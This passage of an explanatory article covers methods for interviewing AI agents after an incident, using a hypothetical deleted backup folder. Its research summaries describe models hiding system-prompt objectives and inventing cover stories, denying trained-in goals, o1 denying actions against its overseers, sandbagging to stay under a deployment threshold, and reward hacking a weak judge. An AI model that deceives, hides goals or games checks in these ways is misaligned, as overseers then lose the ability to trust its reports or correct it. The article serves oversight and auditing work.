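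Models' answers to the follow-up question don't establish Mehta's conclusion that they see hints and choose not to report them. The hint was still in the context, so a model could find it by rereading the original question, whether or not it had played any part earlier. The follow-up question also suggests its own answer. In a separate control, Mehta told models in advance to look for hints and then gave them questions without any, and they reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials. Because that instruction came before the task, the control doesn't measure how often the follow-up question produces false confessions, but it does show that models readily report what they have been told to look for, even when it isn't there.

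Noticing a hint is also different from following it. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw a tag that marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, but gave the right one. When asked, it said that it had noticed the tag and disregarded it. Its original explanation had left out nothing important.

Mehta's figures conflict on the most important cases, those in which a model followed a hint without saying so. One table lists 317 such cases in which the model then denied the hint and 65 in which it admitted it, but the confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials in the relevant parts of the experiment. The figures could both be right if the 317 replies admitted noticing the hint and denied only that it had any influence, but Mehta does not define the categories that way. The single-author preprint therefore supports the claim that models mention hints far more often when asked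 directly than when not asked, but it doesn't establish how often a model will deny something that did influence it.

Hao and colleagues' question falls between these cases. "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" is a request for reasons, so leaving out the real one is worse than failing to volunteer it unasked. But nobody asked the models whether the inserted reason had affected them, and some that cited diversity of fields might have said yes if pressed.

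### Information that arrives through tools

Most experiments so far have put the cue in the user's message, but the agent in the backup case found the note by calling a tool, which is how agents get most of their information.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. To compare the two routes directly, they put the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The material was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw information, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

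They then took the answers that matched the user's leanings and measured how often the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than a mention of the cue, since a model can note in its trace that the user is a conservative without connecting this to its answer. They used only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, to reduce the chance of counting views it would have expressed anyway.

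On all 15 models, the traces recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the material was raw, and on every model they recorded it least often when the material was both raw and from a tool.

The note in the backup case is a plain statement that came from a tool. The file dates are raw tool output, from which the agent had to infer that the folder was still in use. If the pattern carries over, the dates are the item most likely to affect an agent without appearing in its reasoning. It may well not carry over, because Gema and colleagues studied users' preferences, not facts about files, and they wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from its result. They also scored the reasoning at the time and asked no questions afterwards.

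One attempted remedy was an instruction to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in disclosure between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces disclosed less about cues in the user's message. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models disclosed more about what they got from tools. Asking an agent where it learned something is still sensible, but it won't reliably reveal information the agent got from tools.

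Agents may also write nothing when they act. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) put three open-weight models in situations where something in memory contradicted a set procedure, which is similar to an agent's note contradicting the files in front of it. In 98.8% of the 887 runs in which the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text with the call. Over all 1,383 runs, the models mentioned the conflict in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. They mentioned it even less often when given an instruction on how to resolve such conflicts. If the backup agent issued its delete command without comment, it was probably following the usual format of a tool call, and an investigator should not read the silence as a sign that the agent had something to hide.

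The request for approval at step 38 is different because the agent wrote to someone. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a retail agent whose customer wanted to cancel one item from a pending order, but the system could cancel only the whole order. The agent told the customer about this restriction when it had no separate space for private thought, but when it had to think privately first, it recorded the restriction in its private thoughts and left it out of its message. The backup agent may have left out the note's age in the same way. If so, the note's date will be in the agent's reasoning trace even though the engineer never saw it.

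### Are planted cues a fair test?

Disclosure rates from these experiments may not apply to real decisions, such as what to do about a server with a full disk. The experiments add cues such as "the answer is B" to quiz questions. Planted cues are usually conspicuous, and most of them push the model towards a mistake, whereas real influences are often subtler and often helpful.

It is hard to know whether the published rates would be too high or too low for a case like the note. A model should find a conspicuous cue easier to name than a subtle one, which would make the rates too high. But many planted cues are also improper, like the stolen answer key, and a model may avoid mentioning those for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary note, which would make the rates too low. Acknowledgment also depends on whether the cue is helpful. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers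 on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model has little reason to mention information that fits what it was already going to do. The note fitted the agent's task very well, since it identified a large folder to delete.

The rates also depend on the classification method. *Lie to Me* reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of that size between two models may therefore come from the method, but the gap between 1.0% and 70.9% in Hao and colleagues' results is too large to explain this way.

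The counterfactual test also has a weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuited to models' explanations of themselves, partly because deleting a comma can change a model's output. If so, a changed answer does not prove that the model responded to what the cue meant. It therefore helps to repeat each version many times and to add a version with a trivial edit, to see how much the behaviour varies on its own. This is less of a problem for Hao and colleagues, because their insertions cut the appearance of the expected item by 56 to 93 percentage points in the intended direction, which a trivial edit would not do consistently across 50 requests.

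One objection to inserting reasons is that a model may not recognise the text as its own thought, in which case it may not be dishonest when it fails to admit to it. Hao and colleagues tried to answer this by asking for five important American presidents and putting the same hateful reason for leaving out Lincoln in one of three places. When the reason was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 said that it had left out Lincoln because the user had told it to. When it was in the system prompt, the model's reasoning attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The model continued in the first person, as though the decision were its own, only when the reason was in the reasoning trace.

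This is one model and one request, and the inserted text itself contained the words "my own decision". A model that repeats them may only be continuing in the same voice, so the objection gives some reason not to call the models liars. But it doesn't make their explanations accurate, because the inserted text caused Lincoln or Einstein to disappear, whoever wrote it. A model could have reported that it had followed a strange instruction in its reasoning, and a few replies did almost exactly that.

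### Putting the question about the note

An agent may leave out a real influence on its decision when the interviewer asks an open question, but asking about a specific influence may lead it to report one that never existed. The interviewer can ask some restarted copies of the agent the open question and others the specific one.

The first group of copies gets the open question: "What information led you to delete the folder? For each item, say where you got it and what you concluded from it." The last part is meant to elicit the link between the information and the action, which the traces in Gema and colleagues' experiment often lacked.

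The interviewer gives a second group of copies a list of what the agent had read by step 41, in the order it read them. The list includes the engineer's instruction, the note, the folder listing, the approval and at least one file unrelated to the folder. She asks, "Which of these, if any, affected your decision to delete the folder, and how?" If many copies also cite the unrelated file, they are agreeing to whatever she offers, and she should discount what they said about the note.

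Only a third group gets the direct question, which should be split into the two parts that Mehta's wording combined. The first, "What did you know about when the note was written?", is about what the agent had noticed. The second, "Did the note affect your decision to delete the folder?", is about influence. Neither question describes the note as "outdated". *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception in language models, uses an even more pointed question, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", which requires the model to predict its own behaviour as well as report an influence.

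The agent will very likely cite the note however she asks, and so will any other model that reads the transcript. To check whether they are right, she needs to reverse the planted-cue test by removing a real cue. She restarts 20 copies from just before step 12 with the original note, 20 with the sentence about the backup folder removed, and 20 with that sentence slightly reworded. Because she changes nothing before step 12, any encrypted reasoning from the earlier steps should remain valid. If 18 copies delete the folder with the original note, 17 with the reworded one and 16 with the sentence removed, the agent would probably have deleted the backups without that sentence, even if every copy she interviewed blamed the note.

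## Asking about goals, including goals the agent may hide

Question 3 of the schedule, "What was your aim at step 41?", has several true answers. The engineer had asked the agent to free 200 gigabytes. At step 41 the agent was pursuing a narrower goal, perhaps removing the largest item it could find or completing a deletion the engineer had already approved. Its training may also have given it a lasting preference, such as putting finishing ahead of checking.

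An agent can report one kind of goal correctly and miss another. The assigned task is in the engineer's message, so the agent only has to repeat it. The subgoal may be in the reasoning trace, if the agent can still read it. A preference from training is in the model's weights. It appears nowhere in the transcript and shows only as a pattern across many choices. The answer "I was trying to free disk space" is true, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to let the same agent clean another server, because it leaves out any such preference.

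The interviewer would do better to split the question into three: what the engineer wanted, what the deletion at step 41 was meant to achieve, and how much weight the agent gives to speed, space and the risk of losing data when it chooses what to delete. The third answer is the hardest to check, because nobody knows the true weights.

### Preferences that researchers put there

Researchers get round this by training a known preference into a model and then asking about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between -100 and 100, and the character preferred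 whichever option had the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the option's value on one attribute, adjusted so that square feet and star ratings are comparable, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. The models trained on 50 choices per character, without access to the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not guess his preferences from common sense.

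The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and state how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the models could infer an answer.

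| Correlation between stated weights and weights recovered from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Control: the original models' statements, compared with the trained models' choices | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no trained preferences, before reporting training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
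| New characters with no trained preferences, after reporting training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The control shows that the models were not just guessing what most people would want. But a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for less than a third of the variation in the real ones. Training the models to report their weights helped a good deal, even though each model practised on half the characters and was tested on the other half. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

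They do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without introspection. The results for new characters are even harder to interpret, because a model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer can use the same common-sense idea of him to make the choice and to describe it. An agent under investigation is closer to this second case, since nobody gave it random preferences. If it says that it gives heavy weight to the risk of losing data, it may be right only because most competent agents do.

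### Acting on a preference without being able to state it

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same kind of characters to follow the open-weight model Qwen3-32B through training. They measured at two points how well its choices matched the intended weights and how well its stated weights matched its choices.

| | Choices against intended weights | Stated weights against choices |
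|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model acted on preferences that it could barely describe. It still gave five numbers when asked, and an interviewer could not have told from the numbers that they were unreliable. The model later reported its preferences accurately, although the researchers never trained it to report them.

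It did not emerge in every model. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned to choose well, but their stated weights were *negatively* correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain why. The researchers ran most of these tests with the model's reasoning switched off. When they let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports did not show the same early decline, but this was only one training run.

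So an agent can describe its preferences wrongly without intending to mislead. A report can also be accurate without coming from the preference it describes, if the model has learned separately to choose in a certain way and to say that it does. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded when the process it describes also causes it, and they devised a test for groundedness that does not depend on what the report says.

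For the test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but the one on the earlier checkpoint reported inaccurately and the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to making choices and to stating weights, then compared the two patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

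They backed this up by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, so the two tasks seemed to rely on the same mechanisms.

The test can't yet show whether one agent's answer is grounded, because scores varied so much among the accurate reporters that the two groups overlapped. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier one, so some of the difference may come from other effects of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues also looked at the earlier checkpoint alone, where reports were more accurate for some of the 100 characters than for others. Similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20 there, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

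An investigator can still use the simpler half of the method, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. She writes several dozen pairs of imaginary folders that differ in size, the date of the newest file, what a note says about the folder, and whether a supervisor has approved deletion. She asks fresh copies of the agent which folder in each pair they would delete, and estimates from their answers how much each factor influenced the choices. She also asks other copies how much each factor matters to them. If they say that file dates matter a great deal but the estimated influence is near zero, the self-description is wrong, whatever the reason. The main weakness is that the folders are imaginary, and an agent may choose more carefully on a questionnaire than at step 41 of a long job.

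### Agents with instructions to keep a secret

None of these models had a reason to mislead. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asked OpenAI's o1 follow-up questions after it had acted against its overseers in a test. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports that o1 mostly denied what it had done and stuck to the denial. That model is now old, so the result is not a good guide to how often a current one would do the same.

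Li, Phuong and Tan ran a larger experiment on GPT-4.1. The model worked on four long tasks of 20 to 150 turns each. In the system prompt, the researchers gave it a hidden objective alongside the user's and told it to keep the hidden one confidential. In one task, an agent arranging travel had to book only one airline, even though its flights cost far more. In control runs, the model had only the user's objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model what it had been trying to do.

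Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly, so its F1 score was 0. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning finds with the share of admissions that are true, and a perfect score is 1.) Further questions recovered none of the objective's details.

The researchers then trained the model on 770 short conversations unrelated to secret goals. In each one, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. After this training, the F1 score on the hidden objectives rose to 0.98. The model falsely admitted to an objective in at most 1% of control runs. The questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

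Their results on wording partly conflict with the advice to start with an open question. The most effective sequence started with a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret objective, then moved to more open questions. When the researchers dropped the multiple-choice question and asked more open versions of the next question, such as "What is your secret objective?", the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether it had been transparent or had followed its rules also worked fairly well. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some hidden objectives were not obviously harmful.

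Both pieces of advice can be right, because a narrow question seems better at getting past a refusal, and the interviewer can save it for a separate group of restarted copies. She should also ask it of an agent that she knows has no hidden objective, to see how often the question produces a false admission.

The interviewer can push harder with prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Li and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, which already disclosed up to 40% of the details without any special training. When its answer began with "My secret objective is", it disclosed all of them. But when they gave the model a harmless cover story to fall back on, disclosure of the true details fell by 40 to 48 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The cover story appeared in at least 97% of the interrogations, and Claude sometimes added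 invented details to it. A prefilled answer is therefore a useful lead, but the interviewer shouldn't accept it as true without other evidence.

The 0.98 also needs qualification. The hidden objective was in the system prompt, so anyone who had saved the agent's full input could have read it there. Questioning would help most when the investigator can't see the prompt, such as when a customer investigates a vendor's agent. The model also confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had managed to do it, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 100%. An investigator would need the action log to determine whether it acted on the objective.

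The training may not have worked purely by making the model more honest, because it also made the model less obedient. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time before retraining and 61% after. A model that is less likely to follow system prompts will also be less likely to follow an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

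### When the goal is in the weights

A preserved prompt doesn't reveal a goal that came from training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built to study this problem, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty in international politics. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly, because the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator then tries to identify each model's hidden behaviour.

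The investigator's most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, perhaps because documents can describe the behaviour rather than only show it. Training the models more strongly to avoid discovery also made them harder to expose.

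In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tried different methods for helping an AI auditor guess the secret, and those based on prefilling worked best in every setting.

These experiments show that a model can directly deny having a goal that shapes everything else it writes. They do not show how often ordinary models lie about their goals, because the researchers trained these models to give the denials. If the backup agent answers "no" to "Do you prefer finishing quickly to checking?", that answer should count as almost no evidence until the investigator has looked at how the agent behaves across many varied tasks.

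### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to change the incentives instead. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a confession on request after it has answered. The confession lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any doubts or difficult judgements. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a broken rule never reduces the reward for the original answer.

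Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare asking a model for a confession to giving it a tip line on which it can turn itself in and collect a second reward while keeping the first. They argue that the model will tell the truth because an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it earns more by cheating. If it then denies cheating in its confession, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it knows how it cheated and can point to the evidence. If the judge accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, the model earns more by admitting that it cheated.

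An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

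OpenAI reports that, on average across its tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. If that is a share of all runs, as the wording suggests, the share of bad behaviour that went unconfessed must be larger. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the runs, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake.

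In the backup case, an investigator would worry about confusion. If the agent believed the note and never noticed the file dates, it has nothing to confess. The method rewards a model for admitting what it knows it did wrong, but can't make it notice what it missed.

Motives are a second weak point, and they matter more for questions about goals. Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to admit to bad behaviour, but apparently less likely to do so on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, which the researchers describe as borderline, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

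This fits OpenAI's own argument about incentives. A judge can check a wrong answer against the transcript, so admitting to it is a safe way to earn the reward. The model's reason for giving that answer is much harder to demonstrate, and a judge that can't verify a motive may reward a plausible one as readily as a true one. Since the training works without independent knowledge of what the model did, it could also teach a model to produce confessions that judges find convincing. OpenAI's results don't show this happening on a large scale, but they come from the company that invented the method, which tested one model after a small amount of training.

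A confession also covers only what the form asks for. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer their questions honestly but not mention a problem they didn't ask about, whereas a reasoning trace might reveal it. When they gave an automated monitor the confession instead of the trace, the monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias, although confessions helped in some cases.

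They also suggest that a model may have an advantage in confessing to its own conduct, because it can still draw on the internal states behind its answer. They have not yet tested this by comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they had their retrained model answer for an ordinary GPT-4.1 by reading its transcripts. The retrained model detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than when it answered for itself, but it recovered fewer details and lost its resistance to cover stories. A company could therefore question a confession-trained model about the record of an agent that lacks that training, though the model would answer as a well-informed reader, without access to the agent's internal states.

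### Why a boast is easier to test than a denial

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if an agent describes itself in whatever way suits it, testing can refute a false claim that it can tell two things apart, but not a false claim that it can't.

An investigator has two folder listings that are identical except for the date of the newest file, which is last night in one and fourteen months ago in the other. The investigator shows each listing to the agent in a separate conversation and asks whether the folder is in use.

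The agent can't tell the two listings apart, although it claims it can. They look the same to it, so it gives the same answer to both and must get one wrong.

*The agent claims that it can't tell the two cases apart, but it can.* It answers "not in use" both times. An agent that really couldn't read the dates might give the same answers, so the investigator can't tell from the replies which kind of agent this is. More questions don't help, because the agent can keep imitating one that can't read the dates.

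Let P(s) be what the agent perceives when it receives input s, and let E be the function that turns that perception into a reply. If P(s₁) = P(s₂), then E(P(s₁)) = E(P(s₂)) for every possible E, so the agent can't reply differently to the two inputs. If P(s₁) and P(s₂) differ, the agent can still choose an E that gives the same reply to both.

An agent that couldn't see the date might guess. If it says "in use" with probability p, it gets both listings right with probability p(1 - p), which is at most a quarter. If the investigator shows each listing five times, the agent's chance of getting all ten answers right is below one in a thousand.

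The proof assumes that a reply depends only on the current input, so the agent carries no memory from one test to the next. The investigator must also be able to tell the two listings apart, and must test both. For the denial, the proof shows only that perfect imitation is possible. A real agent must know how a less able agent would behave and be competent enough to copy it, and it may make mistakes. Mahran also treats perception as all or nothing, although in real models it is a matter of degree.

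His definition of telling inputs apart is also very generous. A system that can copy out its prompt counts as distinguishing every prompt from every other, even if it understands none of them. Most language models can copy out a short listing. If such a model claims it can do a task and then fails, the test refutes its claim to competence but not, strictly, its claim to tell the inputs apart.

Investigators can get past a false denial, but they have to do more than ask questions. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. The method can reveal something that questioning the original model could not because it changes the model itself.

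Mahran's result is about telling inputs apart, and he does not prove that it extends to goals, though something similar seems likely to hold. If the backup agent says that it always checks file dates before deleting a folder, a single rerun in which it deletes one without checking refutes the claim. If it says that it has no preference for finishing quickly, reruns might not expose a false claim, because the agent could behave patiently in every test that it recognised as a test.

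The investigator has an advantage over the evaluator in Mahran's proof because the investigator can restart a copy of the agent from the saved point before step 41. The copy receives exactly the same input as the original, so it can't tell that anyone is investigating. By Mahran's assumption, it can't behave differently in situations it can't tell apart, except for the ordinary randomness of its answers. It can start to hide a goal only when its input reveals the investigation, and a question about its goals reveals it immediately.

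## Asking what was rejected and what would have changed the decision

Suppose the agent answers question 5 by saying, "I considered archiving the folder, but it would have taken too long." The agent is claiming that, in the original run, it considered archiving before the deletion and that the time archiving would take counted against it. The answer also implies a prediction that the agent would have archived the folder if archiving had been quick.

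The investigator can test only the prediction directly. She tells restarted copies that archiving takes one minute and counts how many archive the folder. If the number hardly changes, time was probably not the obstacle. If it rises sharply, time does affect the model's choice, but the original agent may still have considered only deletion, just as many of Klein's fire commanders considered only one option.

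She should therefore ask three separate questions:

- Which other actions did you consider before step 41?
- Why did you decide against each of them?
- What change in the circumstances would have led you to do something else?

### Forty restarts from step 41

Resampling means restarting an agent many times from the same saved point to see how often it takes each option. The investigator restores a copy of the server as it was before the deletion, so that no restarted agent can touch real data. She restarts 40 copies of the agent from the point just before it began to reason about step 41. If she restarted them after that reasoning, which may already include the decision to delete the folder, nearly all would delete it and she would learn very little.

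| Next action | Copies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 26 | 65% |
| Ask the engineer for confirmation | 10 | 25% |
| Archive the folder | 4 | 10% |
| Anything else | 0 | 0% |

If the agent claims it had no alternative, these counts show that it did, because 14 copies with the same information found one. The counts also show that deletion was not a rare outcome, since the 95% confidence interval for the true deletion rate, based on 40 restarts, runs from about 50% to 78%.

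If none of 40 restarted copies takes some other option, such as compressing the logs, the investigator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 7.5%. If copies take the option with probability p, the chance that none of 40 does so is (1 - p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%. The usual shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of restarts gives 7.5%. An option that copies take 5% of the time would be missing from roughly one set of 40 in eight. To lower the upper limit to 1%, she would need about 300 restarts.

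Frequencies show what the model tends to do from this point, but not what the agent weighed in the original run. The ten copies that asked for confirmation don't prove that the original agent considered asking. Similarly, even if a quarter of fire commanders would have called for a second engine, a commander who didn't call may never have considered it. Conversely, an agent could consider compressing the logs in every run and reject the idea each time, and the count would still be 0 in 40.

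Asking the agent to estimate these shares is a poor substitute for measuring them. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming task was to call any of a list of built-in functions. Its estimate was 92%, but only one of five samples called any of them. Its reasoning mentioned the other way of writing the code but dismissed it as less common. Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But an interviewer could easily encounter the same problem, with the agent describing the standard way to do a task when its own habit is different.

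### Asking about one specific change

In question 10, the investigator asks what information might have led the agent to do something else. She can then ask a counterfactual question, which is about one specific change. For example, she asks several copies of the agent, "If the engineer had replied, 'Yes, as long as nobody has used it this month', would you still have deleted the folder?" Most say they would have checked the file dates and stopped.

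She then restarts 40 copies from step 39 with the engineer's original reply and 40 with the conditional one. Of these, 24 copies delete the folder after the original reply and 21 after the conditional one. A gap of three copies could easily be chance, and it is far from the agent's prediction, which described what a careful agent would do.

The edit has to change only one thing. If the engineer's new reply were "Are you sure nobody uses it?", it would both withhold approval and hint at a problem, so either could explain a drop in deletions.

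Even strong models can be wrong about what would change their answers to simple problems. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem, and both correctly answered 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether the added statement would change its answer, both said no.

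A model can also score well on such questions without being able to tell which edits would change its behaviour. If only 5% of edits do, it will be right 95% of the time by always answering that nothing would change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model does than a rule based only on the overall frequencies. An investigator can guard against the same problem by asking about some edits that change the agent's behaviour and some that don't.

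Models also seem to answer differently depending on whether they are asked about adding an influence or removing one that was already present. In an experiment in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), models estimated quantities such as the total number of black spots on the world's giraffes. In one version of the prompt, the user had made a bet that would send money to a bad cause if the estimate was high. Researchers asked models how adding the bet would shift the estimates in a conversation without it, and how removing the bet would shift them in a conversation that included it. Models generally did worse on the second question, because they were less willing to acknowledge a bias in an answer they had already given.

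Most interview questions are about past decisions, but with restarted copies the investigator can ask about a decision before they make it. She stops some copies just before the engineer replies at step 39 and asks what they would do after each possible reply. These copies have no decision to defend because they have not deleted anything yet.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

The investigator still has to think of the right change to test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search with a pipeline called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

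1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. An investigating agent guesses at a cause, edits the prompt to change it, collects new answers and measures how far the rate of the behaviour moves. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments.
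4. A separate judge model scores how well the results support the explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function adds "min" to a random whole number smaller than "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names had misled it, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The rest of the program might also have confused Gemma, but it was wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. Or it might have avoided pointing out a flaw in the user's code, but it was still wrong 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs.

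Other cases involved tool calls. One model invented a file name, apparently because of a system prompt rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. In another case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a different tool's default setting, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed that setting. An outsider might have guessed that the model picked the name because xQc is a famous streamer.

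An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a company could afford to investigate a deleted backup this way, although replaying a long agent run would cost more than resampling a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

They also used the results to train models to answer questions about themselves. Each question described an edit and asked whether it would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had changed it by 15 or less.

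On separate tests with planted hints, the researchers asked two models, before training, whether removing the hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, whether or not it was true, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B almost always said no. An interviewer would have learned very little from either answer, and could not have discovered this from one interview.

Training on tens of thousands of these yes-or-no questions improved both models' performance on new investigations, on conversations from a different source, and on the hint tests, which the training data did not include. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts.

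Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they trained the models to answer an open question about why they had behaved as they did. In the hint tests, an explanation counted as correct if it blamed the hint only when removing it would have changed the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 (Opus scored 0.64), but the smaller model's did not improve. After training, the smaller model blamed the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it had not.

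A yes-or-no question is easier partly because it supplies the candidate cause, whereas "why" requires the model to find one in its context. The yes-or-no answers used in training were also more reliable because they came from measurements, while the explanations used in training came from the investigator's write-ups and included their mistakes. Another reason, Karvonen and colleagues suggest, is that the training conversations were long and had several possible causes, while the hint tests were short and had one obvious cause.

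In the backup case, the investigator should use the agent's answer to "Why did you delete the folder?" to get ideas for reruns. If the answer is that the disk was nearly full, she can restart copies of the agent with the disk 60% full.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict the model?

An explanation that gives the real reasons for a decision should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this simulatability, and they can use it to judge an open-ended explanation without knowing the true cause of the decision.

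Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. For each case they found a second real record that differed in at most two features. Five other models saw the first case, the tested model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted its answer to the second. They did this once with the tested model's explanation and once without. The researchers then calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

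NSG = (A_with - A_without) / (1 - A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. The NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, that is a gain of 6 out of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30%.

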